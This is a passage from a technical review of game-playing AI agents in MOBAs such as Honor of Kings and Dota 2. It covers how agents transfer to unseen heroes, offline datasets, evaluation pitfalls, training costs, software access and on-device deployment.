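These results are for teams, and the agent chose its own heroes, so it may have played some of the 40 badly and avoided picking them. The 42 matches gave it 210 hero picks (42 × 5), or about five per hero if it picked them equally often, which a good drafter would not do. The 642,047 public matches in May 2020 were easily enough to measure each hero separately, but the paper reports only the overall win rate.

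In October 2020, Tencent was training an agent on all 101 heroes then in the game. Du and colleagues' tests in April 2021 covered 102 heroes, so Tencent had evidently extended its agents to the whole roster by then, though it may have used a different curriculum.

### Heroes are not roles

Tencent's results show that one network can play dozens of heroes, from all six hero types, at professional level. They don't show whether the agent transferred skill from one type to another, such as from mages to tanks. It practised every hero, so it could have learned to play mages and tanks separately within the same network.

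The hero-pool experiment is better evidence of sharing across heroes because it compares how much practice agents needed. But OpenAI drew its heroes at random from all roles, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice with similar heroes helped most with the five test heroes or whether practice with all heroes helped equally.

Tencent's teachers also learned several roles at once. One teacher's fixed team included the mage Diaochan, the marksman Marco Polo and the support Sun Bin.

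A more recent agent has the same limitation to a greater degree. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained one small network to play a support, an assassin, a burst-damage hero, a tank and a carry (a hero that grows strong late in the match) in a simple open-source MOBA. Each role has exactly one hero, so changing the role always changes the hero.

Kieto's agent is more informative about moving a network from one version of a game to another. It trained entirely in a learned simulator, a neural network that imitates the game, before playing the real game. It won 70% of 600 games against the game's supplied policy from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the supplied policy also loses every game from that side when it plays itself. The simulator reproduced lanes and towers well but produced only 17% of the stuns that occur in the real game, so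 the agent used a stun before only 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for its opponent.

To test transfer between roles, researchers could train one agent on five mages and another on five tanks, for the same number of games, and then train both on a sixth mage. If the agent trained on mages learns faster, the number of games it saves measures how much heroes in the same role have in common. The researchers should then repeat the test with a sixth tank, in case training on mages helps more with any new hero. They would need a team mode, and they would have to check which role each hero filled in its matches.

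## Tests on heroes and opponents absent from training

Tencent's 40-hero agent practised every hero it later played against professionals, so its results can't show how an agent performs with a hero it has never played. Wei and colleagues tested this in Honor of Kings Arena in 2022. They used PPO to train a policy to play the mage Diaochan against the behaviour-tree bot, also playing Diaochan. The policy won about 90% of these games. They then stopped training and changed one side's hero at a time. The policy kept Diaochan against other heroes in one experiment and played other heroes against the bot's Diaochan in the second. They ran 98 matches for each pairing and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

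Win rates fell sharply in both experiments. Wei and colleagues plot the results hero by hero but give few exact figures in the text. The worst cases they name are Pei Qinhu and Shangguan Wan'er. The policy never won a match against either hero or when controlling either one.

This policy learned by playing against the bot, whereas OpenAI Five and Tencent's stronger agents learned through self-play. Some of the policy's 90% may come from habits that work only against the Diaochan bot's rules. An agent trained through self-play might transfer better, or at least fail in different ways.

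### A new hero and a new opponent cause different problems

When only the opponent changes, the policy's buttons still do what they did in training, but what it learned about danger may no longer hold. A policy that learned to stand just outside Diaochan's range may stand well within a marksman's range. It may also start and lose fights that it would have won against Diaochan.

When the controlled hero changes, the transition function P_h also changes, so the policy's actions have unfamiliar effects. For example, Diaochan's second skill moves her a short distance, so a policy can learn to use it to escape. The second skill of Luban, a marksman, fires a rocket, so a policy that uses it to escape will make him shoot without moving.

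The hero-specific inputs cause another problem. There are 32 of them, and they cover just four heroes: Diaochan, Jvyoujing, Luna and Luban. Suppose that the unused values are zero while the policy trains on Diaochan. The first layer of the network computes

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is an input and wᵢⱼ is its weight. Training changes each weight in proportion to

∂L/∂wᵢⱼ = (∂L/∂hᵢ) xⱼ

where L is the quantity that training minimises. If xⱼ is always zero, this is zero too, and the weight keeps the random value it started with. When the policy later controls Luna, her seven inputs become active and add noise to the network. OpenAI's surgery avoided this problem by giving new inputs a weight of zero.

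This can't explain every failure, because none of the 32 inputs are specific to Pei Qinhu or Shangguan Wan'er. But the 11 Diaochan inputs, which the policy had learned to use, are presumably blank when it controls another hero. Researchers could measure the effect of the unfamiliar inputs by setting them to zero during the test. If the win rate with Luna then rose, noise from those inputs was part of the problem.

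### Multi-task training and distillation

Wei and colleagues tried two remedies, both using five training match-ups instead of one. Multi-task training trained one policy on all five. Distillation trained five teachers, one for each match-up, and combined them into one student, as Tencent had done for its 40-hero agent. In the opponent experiment, the match-ups were Diaochan against Diaochan, Buzhihuowu, Luna, Ganjiangmoye and Zhongkui. In the experiment that varied the controlled hero, they were each of these five heroes against Diaochan.

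Both remedies improved on the policy trained only on Diaochan, by similar amounts. But the training set now included five of the twenty test match-ups, so only the other fifteen test transfer. Wei and colleagues mark the five trained match-ups in their charts but do not give separate averages, so the size of the gain on the other fifteen is unclear.

The few results that Wei and colleagues name show why the distinction matters. Both remedies won nearly 100% of games with Buzhihuowu as the opponent and again with her as the controlled hero, but she was in the training set both times. The win rates of zero came from Pei Qinhu and Shangguan Wan'er, who were not in it. Wei and colleagues write in one place that the remedies helped in all the test tasks and in another that they helped in many, so it is unclear whether either remedy ever won a game with those two heroes.

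Multi-task training and distillation gave similar results, but multi-task training needs only one training run, so it seems the better choice for a researcher starting from scratch. Distillation makes more sense when the teacher models already exist.

### Hokoff

Qu and colleagues ran larger tests with Hokoff, their collection of recorded games. Most of its datasets contain 1,000 games, which Tencent's trained agents played at various levels of skill. An agent that learns only from recordings can't try an action to see what happens, so it may greatly overestimate the value of actions it has never seen. The methods that Qu and colleagues compared deal with this in different ways:

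- **Imitation** copies the recorded actions.
- **CQL** lowers the estimated value of actions that the recordings don't contain.
- **IQL** and **ICQ** estimate values using only recorded actions. MAICQ is a version of ICQ that trains the team jointly.
- **QMIX+CQL**, which they designed for this game, treats the button, target and direction as if they were teammates, and combines their separate values into one.

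In the 1v1 recordings, both sides play the marksman Luban. For the tests, Qu and colleagues drew heroes at random from a pool of five. In 3v3, each team has three usual heroes, and the pool has two for each of the three roles. The table gives win rates for the easier set of tests. "Untrained" means the agent learned only from games with the usual heroes, and "trained" means its recordings included the whole pool. The recording agent played the recorded games.

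| Mode and method | Usual heroes | Mixed own heroes, untrained | Mixed own heroes, trained | Mixed opponents, untrained | Mixed opponents, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1v1: recording agent** | 50% | – | 23% | – | 77% |
| Imitation | 33% | 6% | 8% | 58% | 59% |
| CQL | 32% | 6% | 7% | 52% | 55% |
| IQL | 32% | 7% | 6% | 51% | 60% |
| QMIX+CQL | 31% | 8% | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| **3v3: recording agent** | 50% | – | 74% | – | 26% |
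| Imitation | 48% | 17% | 57% | 21% | 9% |
| CQL | 40% | 14% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| ICQ | 45% | 20% | 59% | 18% | 12% |
| MAICQ | 38% | 20% | 51% | 13% | 7% |
| QMIX+CQL | 52% | 18% | 56% | 14% | 9% |

Two methods based on the TD3 algorithm generally did worse. Qu and colleagues attribute this to TD3 being poorly suited to choosing actions from a fixed list.

The 1v1 results for new heroes are even worse than they look. Luban is in the pool, so if the test draws heroes evenly, the agent gets its usual hero in a fifth of its games. At a 33% win rate, those games alone would bring the imitation agent's total to

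0.2 × 33% = 6.6%

It won 6% overall, so it may have won almost nothing with the other four heroes. The same calculation explains most of the other methods' wins.

In 1v1, the agents did better against mixed opponents than against Luban because the mixed opponents were easier, not because the agents had become more skilful. The recording agent won 77% of its games with Luban against the mixed pool.

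The 3v3 results are stronger evidence of poor transfer. The recording agent won 74% of its games with the mixed heroes, so the heroes were not weak. The imitation agent won 17% with them, compared with 57% after training on recordings that included them. By this comparison, poor transfer lowered its win rate by about 40 points.

Qu and colleagues conclude that training on mixed recordings substantially improves on the untrained tests. Their results support this for new heroes in 3v3, but imitation rose only from 6% to 8% for new heroes in 1v1 and fell from 21% to 9% for new opponents in 3v3. The quality of the recordings may be the reason, since an agent that copies a losing player will often lose. The recording agent lost 77% of the games in the mixed-hero 1v1 set and 74% of those in the mixed-opponent 3v3 set. Isolating the effect of variety would require datasets with similar win rates.

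Hokoff also tests agents against opponents of an unfamiliar skill level. In the easier 1v1 test, the agents learned from recorded games against levels 0, 2 and 4, then faced level 1. QMIX+CQL won 32% of its games, as much as when it trained on games against level 1, while imitation won only 19%. In the harder test, the agents learned from the same three levels and faced level 5, which is stronger than all three. QMIX+CQL won 8% and imitation 4%, compared with 20% and 13% when the recordings included level 5. An opponent between two familiar levels therefore seems easier to handle than one above them all, though the recordings also differed in other ways.

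### Does transfer follow hero type?

If skill transfers mainly between heroes of the same type, an agent trained on Diaochan should do better with another mage than with a marksman. The published results are not enough to confirm this, and some of them are evidence against it.

Shangguan Wan'er, one of the two heroes with whom the Diaochan policy never won, is a mage like Diaochan. All five heroes in Hokoff's 1v1 pool are marksmen, yet the imitation agent rarely won with the four it had not trained on. In 3v3, win rates fell sharply even though each new hero took the same role as the one it replaced, as when Zhuge Liang replaced Diaochan as the mage. Sharing a type or role is therefore not enough for good transfer. Hokoff does not test a marksman specialist on a tank or a mage, so transfer across roles might be even worse.

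In an appendix, Wei and colleagues also trained a separate policy on each of five heroes, against a bot playing the same hero, and tested it on the other four. The policies trained on Luna and Buzhihuowu did best against new opponents, and the Buzhihuowu policy did best at controlling new heroes.

This doesn't necessarily make Buzhihuowu the best hero to learn from. In the tests with new opponents, the policy keeps its starting hero, so a strong hero will look like a good source of transfer. In the tests with new controlled heroes, the opponent apparently remains the starting hero's bot, so Buzhihuowu would also look like a good source if its bot were weak. The near-100% win rates in the remedy experiments suggest that Buzhihuowu may be a strong hero with a weak bot. A fairer comparison would test all five policies on the same match-ups.

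The five starting heroes are probably those used for the remedies. If so, all of them are at least partly mages, so the appendix can't be used to compare types. Luna is also a warrior and Buzhihuowu an assassin, which could mean that heroes of mixed type are better to learn from, but two heroes are too few to tell. The types are also loose, and esports.gg's *all playable heroes in honor of kings hok* notes that some heroes fit more than one.

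The fifteen untrained match-ups could partly show whether skill transfers between heroes of the same type. Tencent AI Lab's list of the Arena's heroes includes at least five marksmen, along with assassins and warriors, though it names only 19 of the 20 heroes. If training on five mages helped the agent play other mages more than it helped with marksmen, that would suggest such transfer. Wei and colleagues don't sort their results by type, and with so few untrained mages, the answer would be uncertain anyway.

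Similarity between characters can be measured without relying on labels by timing how quickly a network trained on one character learns to play another. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did this with six characters from *Super Smash Bros.*, a fighting game in which each character has its own moves. It switched each trained network to another character and measured how long the network took to reach an average reward of zero against a fixed set of opponents. Trained networks reached it much faster than networks starting from scratch, especially when the two characters were similar. Fox and Falco, whom players consider near-copies of each other, grouped closely together. The networks were trained further after the switch, so this is not zero-shot transfer. But the same measurement on 20 Honor of Kings heroes would show whether the official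 hero types match the groups within which training transfers quickly.

### When win rates are stuck at 0% or 100%

A win rate of zero provides very little information about transfer, because a policy that loses its turret within a minute and one that nearly wins both score zero. Zero wins in 98 matches also doesn't prove that the agent can't win, since a true win rate of up to about 3% would be consistent with that result.

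Under the Elo formula, an agent rated d points above its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If a new training method makes an agent 200 Elo points stronger, an agent that was winning 50% of its games will win 76%, but one that was winning 1% will win only 3%. The win rate of an agent that already wins 99% can also barely rise. A chart of win rates can therefore make the method look useless on the hardest heroes even if it adds as much strength there as anywhere else.

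The uneven quality of the bots adds to the problem, since a lower win rate against one hero may reflect only a better-written bot.

Wei and colleagues provide trained opponents at several skill levels, because agents from different stages of training might all score about the same against only one level. With several levels, at least one is likely to produce a win rate far from 0% and 100%. In their example, a Diaochan agent plays against Buzhihuowu at different levels.

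Hokoff has eight levels of graded opponents for 1v1 and nine for 3v3, but the gaps in strength between levels are uneven. In 1v1, level 3 beats level 2 in 59% of games, a gap of about 63 Elo points, while level 4 beats level 3 in 97%, a gap of about 600. In 3v3, levels 2 and 3 are equally strong. Researchers should therefore report the win rate against each level, not only the highest level an agent can beat. Qu and colleagues measured the levels only with the usual heroes and warn that the order may change with others. This seriously limits hero tests, and it would be better to rate the opponents separately for each hero.

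When every agent loses, other measures, such as survival time, can help compare them. In the MOBA that Kieto used in 2026, no agent won from one side of the map, but an untrained policy lasted about 1,090 steps, the trained one 1,290, and the game's supplied policy 2,270. Survival time only supplements the win rate, since an agent could learn to delay defeat without getting closer to winning.

Choosing the best version of an agent by its test score also inflates the result. Kieto found that a policy chosen for its 45% win rate over 60 games won 34% of 300 new games. Researchers should therefore choose which version to report without looking at its results on the unseen heroes.

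### Unseen opponents and actions in other games

Kieto's 2026 agent trained with every hero it played, so its results don't show how it would perform with unseen heroes. Recent tests with held-out opponents or actions come from other games.

Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents to play Ryu in the fighting game *Street Fighter II* against a bot that also played Ryu. They then tested the agents against 11 other characters, playing 20 games against each. The agents differed in how many frames they held each action before choosing another. The last column gives the average over the 11 new opponents.

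| How long the agent holds an action | Win rate against Ryu | Average against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 frames | 89% | 11% |
| 16 frames | 100% | 7% |
| 4 to 16 frames, at random | 80% | 33% |
| 4 to 16 frames, chosen by the agent | 83% | 25% |
| 4 to 16 or 32 frames, chosen by the agent | 100% | 22% |

The agent with random timing did best against new opponents, although it was the weakest of these five against Ryu. Perhaps the random timing kept it from relying on one exact routine, much as randomised health and speed helped OpenAI's 1v1 bot. But with 20 games per opponent, the evidence is only suggestive.

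Nguyen and colleagues found that their agents tended to repeat the same few moves, which happened to beat the Ryu bot. This supports the suspicion that the Diaochan policy's 90% partly reflects the weaknesses of one bot. They also trained the fourth agent in the table further against each new opponent separately, with a fifth as much training as it had originally received. Its average win rate rose from 25% to 58%, but it still won only 5% of games against Ken and Sagat.

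*VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, changes the team that the agent controls. An agent trained on one team beat an agent trained on 30 teams in 92% of games with familiar teams, but the 30-team agent won 67% of their games with four unseen teams. The benefit of training on more teams may level off, since an agent trained on 10 teams won 55% of games against the 30-team agent with the unseen teams.

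The problem of buttons with new effects has a more direct solution, which is to describe each action by what it does. Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, tested this in a physics game in which the agent places tools to guide a ball towards a goal. A network watches a few recordings of how a ball behaves around each tool and turns them into a list of numbers, c_a. In simplified form, the policy then chooses tool a with probability

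π(a | s) = exp u(c_a, s) / Σ_b exp u(c_b, s)

where u is a learned score for using a tool with those properties in state s. The policy can score a new tool as soon as it has the recordings, with no further training.

When the agent had only tools absent from training, with five recordings of each, it reached the goal in 23% of attempts at the easiest of three tasks. Two earlier methods reached it in 5% and 3% of attempts. On the hardest task, the agent never succeeded with five recordings per tool, and succeeded in 8% of attempts with nine. During training, Alchihabi and colleagues blended the descriptions of different tools to create artificial ones. Without this step, success on the easiest task fell to 7%.

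A MOBA agent could use the same idea by watching recordings of a new hero's skills before its first match. This would be harder than placing tools, because a skill's value also depends on the opponent, the hero's other skills and the timing.

*SIMA 2* (2025) tests a much larger change, moving an agent to whole games absent from its training. The agent did better than its predecessor in both *Minecraft* and the survival game *ASKA*. On samples of the tasks, people succeeded only about 19% of the time in *Minecraft* and 32% in *ASKA*. Such a test can show that an agent generalises broadly, but it can't isolate the effect of new abilities because too much changes at once, as with a switch between Atari games.

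## What it costs to use these games, and who can

To test an agent on heroes it hasn't trained on, a researcher needs a version of the game that a program can play, permission to use it, and enough computing power to train agents. OpenAI and Tencent had all three for the full game. Most universities don't, but 1v1 experiments need far less computing power.

### The scale of OpenAI Five

Researchers measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 calculations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 in total. Berner and colleagues estimate that OpenAI Five had used 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50, by the time it played OG. Rerun, which OpenAI later trained from scratch, used about 150.

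These figures cover only the GPUs that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Another 30% went to the GPUs that chose actions during training games, 30% to the processors that ran the games, and 10% to everything else.

In April 2019, OpenAI said that OpenAI Five had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years, or 250 years for each day of training. That is about 40,000 times as much practice as a professional who had practised for 10,000 hours, which is a little over one year of continuous play. OpenAI named learning from less experience as a next challenge for reinforcement learning.

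Each update to the network used a batch of 1 to 3 million steps of play. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs each processed 120 samples of 16 steps:

1,536 × 120 × 16 = 2,949,120

Large batches shortened training but used more computation. In small experiments, training with batches of 983,000 steps, the size used for Rerun, reached a TrueSkill rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as training with batches of 123,000. It also needed eight times the hardware, so it used 8/2.5 = 3.2 times as much computation. By this estimate, a group with an eighth of Rerun's hardware could have trained a similar agent in five months instead of two, with about a third of the computation. Berner and colleagues think it would have taken longer, because large batches seemed to help more as the agent improved.

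### Stale and repeated data

PPO works best on games that the current policy has just played. If version N of the network played a game and training is now updating version M, the staleness of that data is M − N. After every 32 updates, OpenAI sent a new version to the machines playing the games.

Early in the project, the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and training on it was often useless or harmful. Berner and colleagues later delayed the data on purpose and found that a lag of about eight versions, only a few minutes, slowed learning significantly. The final system aimed to use data no more than one version old.

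Removing staleness completely would have slowed training overall, because machines would have had to wait for one another. An agent trained that way learned about as much from each update, but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

Sample reuse is the average number of times training uses each piece of data. When OpenAI's agent used its data two or three times, it learned about half as fast. At about six uses, its rating seemed to level off below 75, worse than a hand-written bot. Reuse therefore did little or nothing to reduce the total number of games needed. Using each sample twice halves the number of games needed per hour, but the total stays the same if learning takes twice as long.

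The best result came from an average reuse of only 0.57, which means OpenAI produced more data than it could use. Training picks samples at random, so even at an average of one use, some samples come up twice and others never. If u is the average number of uses, the share of training data that repeats earlier data is roughly

1 − (1 − e^(−u)) / u

This is 37% when u is 1 and 24% when u is 0.57.

### What it costs to beat the Arena's bot

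Wei and colleagues trained an agent in Honor of Kings Arena on one GPU through self-play, with Diaochan on both sides, until it could beat the built-in bot. They varied the number of processor cores running the games. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures, including the Arena's rate of 4.34 million samples an hour on ten cores.

| Processor cores | Hours to beat the bot | Uses of each sample | Core-hours | New samples, in millions |
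|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.16 | 23.8 | 788 | 340 |
| 256 | 1.67 | 10.6 | 428 | 190 |
| 512 | 1.08 | 5.2 | 553 | 240 |
| 1,024 | 0.90 | 2.7 | 922 | 400 |
| 2,048 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 1,823 | 790 |

In every row, the GPU trained on about 1.2 to 1.3 billion samples an hour, counting repeats. Adding cores only reduced the share of repeats, so the experiment also tests sample reuse. With 256 cores instead of 128, the agent used each sample 11 times instead of 24, which cut the training time by a factor of 3.7. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that heavy reuse is harmful.

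But moderate reuse did reduce the number of new samples needed here. The agent needed 190 million when it used each sample 11 times, compared with 790 million when it used each one 1.3 times. The easier goal may explain the difference from OpenAI's result, since Wei and colleagues describe the bot's Gold rank as an entry level for people.

At the Arena's low cost, researchers can therefore train an agent that beats an entry-level opponent with one hero, while OpenAI used its budget to train a team that beat world champions. Honor of Kings also has a smaller map, fewer hero skills and shorter matches than Dota 2, as Li and colleagues note.

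Tencent's 2019 agent is a closer comparison, because it beat professionals in the same 1v1 mode. If each hero were trained on 18,000 cores for 80 hours, as in the tests on Di Renjie, it would need 1.44 million core-hours, about 2,600 times as many as the 512-core run in the table.

### Who can get the software

OpenAI did not release its training environment, and Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that the company had published only an overview. OpenAI first used Dota 2's scripting interface for bot writers, but collecting the game state through it was slow, so OpenAI switched to a faster method that it added with Valve's help. Another group could start with the same interface but might not get Valve's help.

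Honor of Kings Arena is more open. Its training code has an Apache licence, which lets anyone change and share it. The game engine is encrypted, and its licence allows only non-commercial use. Researchers can redefine the rewards and observations, but they can't read the engine's code to see exactly how a skill works.

Tencent's code repository, *hok_env* (2022), now also includes a 3v3 mode. Users have to apply for a licence file and the game engine, which runs on Windows, or on Linux through a compatibility layer. As of May 2025, the repository had last been changed in July 2024. Tencent's wider research platform was still supporting new work in 2026, including an attempt to run agents on phones.

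*Mini Honor of Kings* offers smaller tasks for researchers with limited computing power and a map editor for designing new ones. Tencent requires a licence file for this environment too.

Anyone can download the Hokoff datasets of recorded games and train an agent on them without running matches to generate experience. Measuring the agent's win rate still requires the game, and the instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *HoK Offline* include installing the Honor of Kings environment and its engine.

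Open simulators avoid the licence. Softmax's *Derk's Gym* is an ongoing contest based on Ocean MOBA, a lightweight 5v5 game written in C that comes with the reinforcement learning library PufferLib. The game has three lanes and 24 towers, and each action has six parts, with 7 × 7 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,176 combinations. Before each match, contestants choose three items for their heroes from a list of 12. Such a game has no professional circuit, so researchers can't use it to compare an agent with highly skilled people.

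A simulator designed for research can also be much faster. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simulator for another strategy game that reaches 42.8 million frames a second on one GPU by running about 262,000 games at once. The Arena produces about 1,200 samples a second on ten cores. A MOBA simulator would probably be slower than the Generals.io one because the rules are more complicated, but even at a hundredth of the Generals.io speed, it would generate training data quickly.

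### Game updates

During training, OpenAI moved its agent to three major new versions of Dota 2: 7.19 in August 2018, 7.20 in December 2018 and 7.21 in April 2019. Version 7.20 changed the map, added items and gave heroes another item slot. Repeating the agent's match against OG would require both the agent and the exact version of the game from that week.

Updates also made it hard for OpenAI to measure its progress. OpenAI reported that the agent that beat OG won 99.9% of games against the one that had lost at The International eight months earlier. Both agents had to play the latest version of Dota 2, which the older one had never trained on, so the figure exaggerates the improvement. Berner and colleagues suspect that the same bias contributed to a sudden rise in the agent's ratings around the time of game version 7.20.

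Researchers who use the Arena can keep using the same version of the engine and repeat each other's experiments exactly. But the live game keeps changing, so comparisons with current professionals become less fair over time.

Updates are useful for research on adaptation because each one changes some rules and leaves the rest alone. A researcher could stop training an agent just before an update, test it on the new version, and then count how many games it needs to catch up with an agent trained on that version.

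This test needs at least one opponent that has adapted to the new rules, because two old agents could keep winning half their games against each other even if both played the new version worse than the old one. OpenAI's surgeries came close to such a test, but OpenAI often changed the agent's inputs and actions at the same time as the game.

### Agents that run on phones

OpenAI Five and Tencent's first agents for the full game date from 2019 to 2021. By 2026, some researchers were working to make strong agents practical to use by reducing the resources they need.

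To fit their 3v3 Honor of Kings agent onto a phone, Yang and colleagues started with a trained teacher network and recorded about two million decisions from its games against itself. They then generated many smaller network designs, each needing 1% to 20% of the teacher's computation, and trained them to match the teacher's action probabilities. They kept the designs on the Pareto frontier, those that no other design beats on one measure without being worse on another. From these they chose one that won over 40% of games against the teacher and took less than half a millisecond per decision.

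The table compares this student with two variants and with two standard ways of shrinking the teacher. Quantization stores the network's numbers less precisely, and pruning removes its smallest weights.

| Version | Win rate against the teacher | Time per decision | Energy per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 50.0% | 5.41 ms | 7.62 mAh |
| Student | 40.3% | 0.44 ms | 0.49 mAh |
| Student with an LSTM | 40.7% | 0.58 ms | 0.72 mAh |
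| Student with the teacher's encoder | 45.2% | 4.66 ms | 6.55 mAh |
| Quantized teacher | 40.2% | 3.06 ms | 4.21 mAh |
| Pruned teacher | 3.3% | 0.44 ms | 0.52 mAh |

The student is 12.4 times as fast as the teacher and uses about a fifteenth of the energy. Its win rate corresponds to a loss of about 68 Elo points.

The student's gain in speed probably matters more than the energy it saves. Even the teacher would use only about 0.15% of a typical phone battery (around 5,000 mAh) per game. But a phone that draws 60 frames a second has 16.7 milliseconds for each one, and the teacher would take up a third of that time whenever it made a decision, while the student would take up less than 3%.

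Adding an LSTM barely helped the student, although Tencent's 1v1 agent was much stronger with one. Either memory matters little in this 3v3 mode, or the small student never learned to use it. The tests covered only eight line-ups from a pool of six heroes, so it is unknown whether compression hurts some heroes more than others.

### Language models in live matches

General-purpose AI models, by contrast, are slow and have no special training for the game. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three of them in live League of Legends matches. The models saw screenshots, used a mouse and keyboard, and had to act while the game kept running. Each of the 36 tasks used a different champion and lasted 5 to 20 minutes. In one, the agent had to reach level 4 with the mage Ahri, kill ten creeps, and raise her abilities to set levels.

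Yu ran each model at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the share of tasks completed and, in brackets, the average time per response.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.0% (7.5 s) | 25.0% (8.4 s) | 16.7% (16.7 s) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% (8.9 s) | 11.1% (11.4 s) | 11.1% (10.3 s) |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash | 5.6% (2.8 s) | 2.8% (3.1 s) | 0.0% (4.7 s) |

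Two experienced players completed all 36 tasks between them. Nearly all the tasks the models completed involved collecting resources or developing a champion. No model killed an enemy champion or helped a teammate kill one when a task required it, even though the enemy bots were set to beginner level.

Delay is part of the problem. GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds to respond at low effort, in which time OpenAI Five would have made 56 decisions. But speed alone is not enough, since the fastest model did worst. Zhong and colleagues dealt with the delay in MOBA-VL by letting a smaller model choose the actions.

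LOLPlay provides little evidence about transfer between champions. Every champion has a different task, so a failure with Ahri could come from her abilities or from the task. Giving several champions the same task would separate these causes.

### Do these games suit only a few groups?

The evidence suggests that research on full matches at professional level needs a large budget and the help of the game's company. OpenAI had a huge budget and help from Valve, which makes Dota 2. Tencent's AI department and game studio paid for the work in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Tencent employees also helped to write the papers on Honor of Kings Arena and on phones, so a lot of the research that appears to be more widely spread still depends on the company.

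Experiments on individual heroes are a different matter. Measuring how well an agent transfers to all 400 pairings in the Arena would require a specialist for each. At the speed of the 256-core run, training them one after another would take

400 × 1.67 hours = 668 hours

or about 28 days, if the other heroes learn as quickly as Diaochan. These specialists would only be good enough to beat an entry-level bot, but that is enough to study why a policy fails with a new hero. Many university clusters could manage it.

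Permission is a bigger obstacle to this kind of research than money. The experiments rely on an encrypted engine that only Tencent licenses, and new groups could not repeat them if Tencent stopped providing it. An open simulator with a large and varied set of heroes would remove that risk, and it could be useful for studying transfer without matching a commercial game in every detail.
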